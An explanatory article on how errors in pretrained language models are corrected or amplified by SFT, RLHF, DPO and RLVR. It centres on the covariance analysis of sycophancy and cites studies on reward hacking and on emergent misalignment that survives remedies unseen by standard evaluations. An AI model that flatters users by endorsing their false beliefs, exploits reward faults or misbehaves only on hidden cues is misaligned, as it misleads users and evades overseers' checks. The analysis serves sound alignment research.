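# How errors in a pretrained language model carry through alignment fine-tuning

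## Base models, post-training, and what it means to amplify an error

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers usually build one in two broad stages. First, in pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which produces a base model. Then they train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and turn down some requests. Post-training is all training after pretraining, and alignment fine-tuning is the part meant to make the model behave as people want.

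Base models repeat falsehoods, lean on stereotypes, state guesses in the same tone as facts, and occasionally produce vicious text. Post-training starts from the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that carry these flaws, and it can reduce them, leave them unchanged, or make them worse. The same round of training can reduce one flaw and worsen another.

### The stages of training

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is the average, over the corpus, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss falls as the model's distribution approaches that of the text, whether or not the text is true or decent. Most of a model's training happens at this stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then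 used 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the models can handle. For the 32-billion-parameter version, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The team included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the models for later training. A modern "base model" has therefore been trained on more than raw web text, and a behaviour found in one may not come from the internet.

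Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining and changes only the text, which now consists of prompts paired with example responses written by people or other models. The model learns to imitate these responses, including their mistakes.

Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, so developers also collect pairwise preferences. To these they fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

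$$\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the formula, a response that scores one point above its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points above should win 88%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that the formula assumes a consistent ranking, but real raters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different raters want different things. The score also reflects whatever raters favour for bad reasons, such as flattery or length.

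Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, to produce responses that score highly. With nothing to hold it back, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the single top-scoring response. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the base or SFT model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for a prompt $x$ as

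$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the harder training pushes towards reward. Many papers, Raheja and Pochhi's survey among them, use the same letter for the penalty coefficient itself, which is the inverse, so a "high β" can mean opposite things in two papers.

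KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, then average over responses drawn from the trained policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one civil and one insulting. The reference policy insults with probability 0.10 and the trained policy with probability 0.01. The divergence is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10), or about 0.071. If training instead raises the probability of an insult from 0.01 to 0.10, the divergence is 0.144, about twice as large, so the measure depends on the direction of the change. If the trained policy gives any probability to a response that has none under the reference policy, the divergence is infinite.

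Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. The best policy under the penalised objective is the reference policy reweighted by reward, so the reward implied by any policy can be calculated as $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on a fixed set of pairs then raises this ratio for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Raheja and Pochhi caution that the KL constraint holds at the solution but nothing enforces it during training.

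Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, keeps the RLHF objective and its KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response, for instance by testing whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. The reward no longer depends on raters' tastes, but it is still incomplete, since a checker that tests only the final number gives the same reward to sound working and a lucky guess.

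Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and in a separate experiment ran RLVR straight from the base model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same three-stage sequence for a model trained on AMD hardware. Both teams released the weights from every stage, as more developers should, because outsiders can't tell at which stage a flaw grew without them. Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no public base version.

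### Three kinds of error, copied or learned

Wrong confidence, or poor calibration, is a mismatch between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right, such as 90% on answers that turn out correct 60% of the time. Wrong associations tie a feature of the prompt to an answer it does not justify, such as an occupation to a sex or a confident tone to truth. Another error is unwanted behaviour with a small but nonzero probability. The output layer of a standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so any threat or slur has some chance of appearing. For most, that chance is negligible, but one with a chance of one in ten thousand is likely to appear many times over millions of conversations. A response can contain more than one of these errors, as when a model states a stereotype with near certainty.

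Some errors are copied from the corpus, which contains misconceptions and conspiracy theories that a model learns if it learns the corpus well. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Their proof uses the fact that any language model can serve as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability and an error otherwise. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus two terms. The first term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second is small when the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining tends to ensure.

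Spelling follows patterns, so the judge does well on it and the model spells well. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate in a simplified setting is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, lists further causes of error. A model may be too crude to represent the pattern. One that predicts each word from only the previous two must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so it is wrong at least half the time across the two sentences, which should end in "her mind" and "his mind". When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3,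 a large Chinese open-weight model, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, correctly answered 1. Other errors come from prompts unlike anything in the training corpus, such as a question about whether a pound of feathers outweighs a pound of lead.

The origin of an error limits what post-training can do about it. A corpus that contains a popular misconception will usually also contain its refutation, so the better answer already has some probability and training can raise it. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces errors of this type, including conspiracy theories. Reweighting a model's answers cannot recover a birthday that was never in the data, so the best available correction is "I don't know". A model that lacks the birthday need not be overconfident. If it assigns equal probability to all 365 dates, it is perfectly calibrated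 but almost always wrong when made to name one.

### Correcting, preserving, amplifying, introducing

Let $p$ be the share of the base model's responses to a fixed set of prompts that show a flaw, as judged by a fixed test, and let $q$ be the share after post-training. Post-training corrects the flaw if $q$ is lower than $p$, preserves it if the two are equal (in practice, within sampling error), and amplifies it if $q$ is higher. Shapira and colleagues use this comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. They measure the average probability that a response endorses a false belief stated or implied in the prompt, and say that post-training amplifies sycophancy when this probability is higher than it was for the base model.

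Percentage points measure such changes poorly. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the rate of a flaw, while a rise from 50% to 52% barely changes it in relative terms, yet both are two points. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, handle this better. Adding 1 to the log-odds takes a rate of 1% to 2.7%, a rate of 50% to 73%, and a rate of 99% to 99.6%. Log-odds also suit RLHF in particular. Shapira and colleagues show that at the optimum of the penalised objective, the change in percentage points includes a factor of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half and vanishes at both ends. The change in log-odds has no such factor. It depends on how highly the reward scores flawed responses compared with sound ones, so two prompts where the reward favours flawed responses equally strongly show equal shifts in log-odds, even if the base model started from very different rates.

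The log-odds scale also has a problem when a count is zero. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports a small test of whether post-training amplifies a latent tendency to use em dashes. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words as a base model and none in 9,241 words after post-training, although the hypothesis predicted an increase. The drop is infinite in log-odds, but it rests on four dashes in ten essays. The paper also reports 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words for an OpenAI model, which could show amplification only in comparison with that model's own base version. Log-odds suit questions about mechanism, but plain rates are the right unit for harm, because the number of cases is what matters to the people affected.

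Some errors can change direction as well as size. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts were AI-written and others that 80% were. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two. The base models shifted by less than that and most of the post-trained ones by more. If a model goes from shifting 1 unit too little to 1 unit too much, its error is the same size but in the opposite direction, so it would be odd to call the error "preserved". For such errors, studies need to report the signed deviation as well as the rate.

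Post-training introduces a flaw, rather than amplifying one, when the post-trained model shows it on the prompts in question and the base model never does. Almost no flaw meets this definition strictly, because the base model gives every token some probability. A workable definition is that post-training introduced the flaw if it never appeared in a stated number of base-model samples. The number matters because a behaviour with a one in 10,000 chance per sample will probably not appear in 100 samples, but has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000.

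Research on useful abilities faces the same difficulty. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a divide over whether post-training elicits what the base model already has or induces new behaviour. In support of the first view, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) sums up evidence that base models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when each draws many samples per problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) recounts that the "aha moments" in which a model stops to revise its reasoning seemed to be a product of reinforcement learning until researchers found them in base models too. Researchers should likewise check the base model for a flaw before concluding that post-training introduced it.

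Amplification also requires both a base model that produces responses with the flaw and a reward that favours them. Shapira and colleagues trace rising sycophancy to the learned reward, and so to the raters' choices, since optimisation only acts on a preference the reward already has. Still, if the base model had hardly ever agreed with false beliefs, optimisation would have had few sycophantic responses to reinforce.

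### Cases that strain the definitions

A flaw's average rate can fall while its rate in one context rises. Suppose a model shows a flaw on 10% of 900 ordinary prompts and 10% of 100 prompts that mention a deadline. If fine-tuning changes those rates to 2% and 40%, the average drops from 10% to 5.8%, and anyone who looks only at the average will report that the flaw was corrected. A claim that a flaw was corrected should therefore specify the set of prompts it applies to. Laubrock's training study contains a real example. He fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of news texts by people and by AI. The added examples improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages, so that human messages tended to score as more AI-like than AI ones.

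A narrow test set can miss a flaw that survives further training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. It tests three remedies: diluting the bad data with other data, training further afterwards, and inoculation prompting, where the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. In various set-ups, the resulting models misbehaved 0% of the time on standard evaluations but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues reminiscent of the bad examples. They did so less often than the untreated model, so the remedies had reduced the flaw both with and without the cues, but had not removed it.

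Differences in prompt format can also confound comparisons between a base model and an assistant. Chat models are trained to use markup that separates the user's words from their own, and base models have seen far less of it. If researchers test the base model on plain text and the assistant in chat format, the difference in results reflects both the change in weights and the change in prompt. The effect of the prompt can be large. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixing the prompt template improved scores by more than the reinforcement learning did. Laubrock compares each pair of models on the identical plain prompt, averages over both orders of the answer options, and marks any comparison across formats as confounded. Testing two models on the same prompts therefore requires the same formatting. If a base model shows a flaw under one format out of five and post-training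 spreads it to the other four, post-training has amplified an existing flaw on those prompts.

Testing both models with identical plain-text prompts isolates what training did to the weights, but hardly anyone uses a chat model through plain text. Chat format is a better measure of what users will encounter, so a study of both questions needs both formats. Some findings hold up either way. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and the result held when the prompt format changed.

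Comparing error rates before and after post-training is hardest when the base model often fails to answer the test questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Suppose a base model gives an actual answer in 20% of samples, and a tenth of those answers show the flaw. Its post-trained version always answers and shows the flaw 5% of the time. The flaw rate then rises from 2% to 5% across all responses, but falls from 10% to 5% among actual answers. Both calculations are correct, but the second may compare different kinds of prompts, because the ones the base model managed to answer may have been the easy ones.

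Laubrock reads the probabilities of the two answer words directly instead of using free text, and excludes from statistical comparison any condition where a model puts less than 30% of its probability on those words. In a test of whether models can judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", two base models in Google's Gemma 3 family put only 18% and 25% on the answer words. He later traced the change in these models anyway, noting that caveat. Such models are best listed as "not comparable" in a results table. A few worked examples in the prompt can sometimes make the test meaningful for a base model, but then the post-trained model should see the same examples.

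### Why fine-tuning is not a thin layer over a neutral core

People often talk about these systems as if each were a neutral base model with a thin layer of manners and refusals that could be removed to recover the original. A serious research hypothesis comes close to this view. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, which holds that pretraining supplies nearly everything a model knows and can do, and that alignment only teaches it what format to use with people. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) collect the evidence for it in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*: a thousand examples can turn a base model into a good instruction-follower, updating under 1% as many parameters as the model contains is often enough, and a well-designed prompt sometimes works without any training. Critics reply that performance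 on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning than that.

To settle what the hypothesis means, Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the shortest program that, given a model's weights, reaches a chosen score on a task. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Reaching the best scores from the pretrained weights alone typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. So adaptation can add little information while having a large effect on what the model readily does. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold the related view that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant.

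Fine-tuning changes the pretrained model itself, which was not neutral to begin with. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that pretraining absorbs the norms, omissions and sampling biases of its data, so there is no neutral state to return to. It also points out that SFT and RLHF update the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge and skills, which makes the result a different policy. Part of the misconception comes from confusing fine-tuning with filters that sit outside the model. In DeepSeek-R1's official app, for example, censorship of topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests comes partly from server-side filters, which can be removed, and partly from the weights. Outside groups have reduced the censorship in the weights by further fine-tuning and by editing parameters, which left reasoning ability largely intact but produced yet another policy.

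Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, to find which weights were responsible for a change in behaviour. In the two models he studied this way, OLMo 2 and Apertus, SFT made judgments of authorship worse through weights in the early layers. If SFT made only superficial changes to a finished model, we would not expect the responsible weights to be there. In the same two models, SFT also repaired poor answers about negated statements, through weights in the middle layers. Simple classifiers that read the base models' internal states could already tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly, so the base models held the information and SFT changed whether their answers used it.

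## When optimising a reward amplifies a flaw

For any single prompt, the RLHF objective has an exact solution. Take each response's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by the exponential of β times the response's reward, and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

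Shapira and colleagues credit this form to work on control and reinforcement learning from 2006 and 2010. With it, one can work out from the reference policy and the reward alone whether training should make a flaw more or less common.

One way to derive the formula is to treat the probabilities as free numbers that must sum to one, and to look for the point where no small change improves the objective. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, does this with a Lagrange multiplier λ that enforces the sum. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives, with β as optimisation strength,

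$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y|x)$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ times a factor that is the same for every response. The probabilities sum to one, so that factor must be $1/Z(x)$.

Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy does as well. Their proof starts from the expression for the reward that DPO also uses, $\frac{1}{\beta}(\ln(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln Z)$. Substituting it into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

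$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^{*}$ is the only policy that reaches the maximum.

An exponential is never zero, so no finite reward can remove a response that the reference policy might give, or add one it would never give. Every flaw in the reference policy therefore leaves some trace at the optimum.

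### From single responses to the rate of a flaw

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response shows the flaw and 0 if it does not. The flaw's rate before training, $p$, is the average of $g$ over the reference policy's responses. Its rate at the optimum, $q$, is the average of $g$ with the new weights, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Because $Z$ is itself the average of $e^{\beta r}$, subtracting $p$ gives

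$$q - p = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}.$$

This is the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues, and it holds at any optimisation strength. Training amplifies the flaw when the covariance is positive, which happens when flawed responses tend to have larger exponential weights than sound ones. Shapira and colleagues use the base model as the reference policy. If the reference is an SFT model, $p$ is that model's rate, which already reflects any effect SFT had on the flaw.

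In the simplest case, all flawed responses to a prompt get one reward and all sound responses get another. The reward gap Δ is the reward for flawed responses minus the reward for sound ones. The formula multiplies the odds of a flaw by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. A flaw that starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. If βΔ is 3, the odds rise by a factor of about 20 and the rate becomes about 17%. If βΔ is 0, the rate stays at 1%. If βΔ is −3, the rate falls to about 0.05%, and a more negative gap would lower it further, but never to zero.

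| Rate before training | βΔ = −3 | βΔ = 0 | βΔ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 1% | 17% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 99% | 83% | 99% | 99.95% |

A mild preference among raters can produce a value of 3, which is a twentyfold increase in the odds of the flawed response over the sound one. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, β is 10 and a reward gap of 0.3 is enough. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model learns that gap when raters pick the flawed response 57% of the time.

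When rewards vary within each group, the general result for a yes-or-no flaw is

$$q - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over flawed responses and $m_0$ its average over sound ones. Shapira and colleagues argue that the factor $p(1-p)$ protects a model that is sure of its answer whatever the user believes, because $p$ is then close to zero. But in the top row of the table the rate still rises twentyfold, and a large enough gap would push even that flaw past 50%.

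### A few high-scoring responses can reverse the direction

When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, so the group of responses with the higher average reward gains probability. As optimisation gets stronger, the highest-scoring responses come to contribute most of each group's average of $e^{\beta r}$, and average reward can be a poor guide to which group gains.

Suppose that 10% of a model's responses to a prompt are flawed and that every sound response has a reward of 1. Of the flawed responses, 99% have a reward of 0, but the other 1% are so charming that the reward model gives them 3. Flawed responses therefore have an average reward of 0.03, far below that of sound ones. With weak optimisation (β = 1), the rate of flawed responses falls from 10% to 4.6%. It rises to 31% at β = 3 and 96% at β = 5, where almost all responses are of the charming, flawed kind that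 originally made up a thousandth of the model's output. A developer who tested only the weakly optimised model would have reported that training roughly halved the rate of flawed responses.

Shapira and colleagues also analyse the opposite case, where the average reward favours the flaw but rare, high-scoring corrections make it less common. They prove that the slope of the flaw's rate with respect to β equals the covariance between flaw and reward under the policy at that β. In the earlier example, low-scoring flawed responses disappear first as β increases, so the reward favours more of the flawed responses that remain, and the slope turns positive.

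### Choosing the best of N responses

Best-of-N selection gives a parallel result without any training. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than $y$. If $y$ is one of the N draws, it wins when none of the other N − 1 scores higher, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of $y$ by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, and

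$$q - p = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right).$$

If no responses tie, this describes best-of-N exactly, whereas an RLHF run only approximates its optimum. Since $U$ is at most 1, best-of-N can raise the rate of a flaw at most N-fold. If 1% of responses are flawed and they outscore all the others, best-of-16 returns a flawed response about 15% of the time. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, so a narrow lead raises a response's probability as much as a wide lead, while in RLHF the size of the reward matters.

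Best-of-N and RLHF behave similarly in practice. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a variant of best-of-N with a random number of draws comes within 0.007 of the KL divergence of the RLHF optimum. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates that optimum without training, by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt and reweighting them. It finds that quality improves with the number of preference comparisons according to the same scaling law as under best-of-N. The same reweighting could estimate how common a flaw will be after RLHF, if the flaw is common enough to appear in the sample.

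### How raters' preferences become a reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues set out to explain a flaw called sycophancy. A user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and add that they think it does. One response agrees, and another explains that it cannot. Raters comparing the two have some log-odds of choosing the agreeing response. If their preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with unlimited data reproduces these log-odds as the difference in reward between the two responses. The average log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response therefore equals the average reward gap between them.

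Reward models do not fit real preferences perfectly, and Shapira and colleagues bound the effect of this error. Let ε be the reward model's average error, on these pairs, in the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response, and let all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then the reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). If δ is 0.1 and the average error is two percentage points, the subtracted term is about 0.22. A preference for agreement of about 56 to 44 on every pair is then enough to guarantee a positive gap.

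The average reward gap is convenient to measure, but it can understate the risk of amplifying agreement. It averages log-odds, which is different from measuring how often raters prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average gap is slightly negative because the rare bad responses score so low. Optimisation discards those responses first, and at any β above about 0.1 the formula amplifies agreement despite the negative average gap.

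Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness. Raters may reward agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or because they share the belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues leave untested. Reward models can inherit other biases from raters in the same way. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Sharma and colleagues also observed that optimising Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, harder against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy.

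### Measuring the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken user to factual questions. In some prompts the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, and in others they doubted the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the team sampled 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three models.

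That share is worrying for a reward meant to favour good answers, but the gap favoured correction on most prompts. The net effect on a model depends on the size of the gaps and on how often the model agrees to begin with, and a count of positive gaps measures neither. Style may also explain part of the result, because a model told to support the user probably writes more warmly and hedges less, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment.

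They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change. They split the prompts by sign and ran best-of-N on a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. Part of this effect was inevitable, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But the gap was measured on responses that other models wrote under instruction, so it could easily have failed to predict how this model would respond without those instructions. A reinforcement-trained version of the same SFT model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model, though this result comes from a single checkpoint.

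### Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy

Preference training often doesn't make models more sycophantic, which suggests that raters' taste for agreement isn't the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on checkpoints from each main training stage of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference training.

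The effect of post-training also depends on the kind of sycophancy. Between the base and final versions of OLMo 3, the rate of abandoning a correct answer under rebuttal fell from 78% to 68%, while a score for social sycophancy, such as validating the user or avoiding direct guidance, rose from 53% to 87%.

None of this contradicts the covariance theorem, which allows a fall wherever the reward favours correction, but it does count against the popular view that preference training causes most of the harm. Raters may still have contributed indirectly, since Yang and colleagues point out that larger, preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data.

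Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already leaned towards an answer asserted in the prompt, and leaned further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving up a correct answer after a bare objection was uncommon in the base models they could test, but every post-trained model did it more often than its base. It was already present after SFT, and Tülu 3's preference stage then reduced it. The high base-model scores that Yang and colleagues report for rebuttals may be due to a harsher test, which used up to four escalating challenges.

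Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the preference data doesn't favour it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 gave in to pushback on 12% of questions after SFT and 32% after DPO. They looked for the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe in the preference pairs and did not find it. The preferred responses agreed with users very slightly less often than the rejected ones, and when only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

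The cause was which model wrote each response. In half the data, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to pushback. The reward that best fits these labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. It is higher for whatever the larger model does more often than the smaller one, even in conversations unlike any in the dataset. When Blank and colleagues trained on this half alone, sycophancy rose to 35%, a shift of about +1.4 in log-odds from the SFT model. When they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%, a shift of about −3.1.

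The reward failed to capture the raters' judgements here, and the model's behaviour then followed that reward. Anyone checking the pairs for sycophantic examples would have approved the dataset. A better check is to measure the implied reward on the model's own responses to relevant prompts.

### Subtracting the gap from the reward

The theory suggests a remedy. Shapira and colleagues ask for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum that is no more sycophantic than the base model. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training reaches it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses the user's false belief, where

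$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

The penalty multiplies the weight of every sycophantic response by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, which is just enough to bring $m_1$ down to $m_0$. When rewards are constant among sycophantic responses and constant among the others, λ is the reward gap between the two groups. On prompts where the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and the penalty changes nothing. The adjustment is minimal because it preserves the ranking within each group.

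The goal is modest because a base model that endorses a false belief 40% of the time will still do so at the same rate. A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might generalise badly, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. They have not trained a model with it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar signal.

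This depends on detecting when a response endorses a false belief. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the trained model's internal activity. Detection is harder because users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a response can endorse a belief by what it leaves out.

Even a detector that misses few sycophantic responses can let the flaw grow. For the flaw that starts at 1% with βΔ = 3, suppose the detector misses one sycophantic response in ten. The penalty removes the advantage of the responses it catches, but the missed ones keep their twentyfold advantage. The true rate rises to 2.9%, and the detector now misses more than two-thirds of the sycophantic responses. Measured with the same detector, the rate would seem to fall slightly, from 0.9% to 0.88%. Developers who use such a penalty need a second, independent test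 to judge the result.

### Real training stops short of the optimum

The formula assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt freely and that it continues until it reaches the optimum. In practice, a change made for one prompt affects others, as the OLMo 3 result shows, and developers stop long before the optimum. Shapira and colleagues accept that such approximations could alter the effects they predict, which raises the question of whether at least the direction of change would stay the same.

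The best evidence that it does comes from the AI company Reflection. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of responses, its log-odds $L$ change at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

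where $g$ now stands for the behaviour's reward advantage in standard deviations and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. The engineers measured $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups of responses before training and fitted the constant on one completed run. The equation then correctly forecast whether particular misbehaviours, such as unnecessary formatting, would grow or shrink under different rewards. A version for the reward itself predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a forecast based only on the best score the model could reach in repeated attempts. The larger number of runs supports the forecasts of reward, and the evidence on misbehaviour is thinner.

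In this equation too, the sign of the reward advantage determines whether the flaw becomes more or less common. Unlike at the ideal optimum, the shift in log-odds depends on how common the flaw already is, because the model can learn only from responses it samples. If the reward advantage stays constant, the equation implies that raising the flaw's frequency from 1% to 17% takes about seven times as long as raising it from 18% to 82%, although both are shifts of 3 in log-odds. An equal shift from 0.01% to 0.2% takes nearly a hundred times as long as the one from 1% to 17%.

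Training corrects a rare flaw more slowly than it amplifies one, because the flaw is sampled less often as it shrinks. Reducing a flaw from 1% to 0.05% takes about 19 times as long as increasing it from 1% to 17%. The ideal formula therefore overstates how quickly a rare flaw will grow, and overstates even more how thoroughly training will suppress one. The equation also has no KL term, so a growing flaw would not stop at 17% and would approach 100% in a long enough run.

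*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when reward hacking, meaning exploiting faults in the reward, will reach half of a model's responses. It finds that the initial policy alone is not enough to predict this, because several parts of the training recipe also affect how a run develops. *PoEM* (2026) combines existing policies to preview the result of reinforcement learning, but nobody has yet tested whether it predicts rare failures that don't appear in the samples used for the preview.

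## Staying close to an imperfect base model

A reward model can be badly wrong about text unlike its training data. The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to text the reference policy would write, and it remains the most popular restraint in RLHF, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This keeps a model safe only if the reference policy is itself trustworthy. Yet developers almost always use the initial SFT model, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that researchers have hardly asked which model should be the reference.

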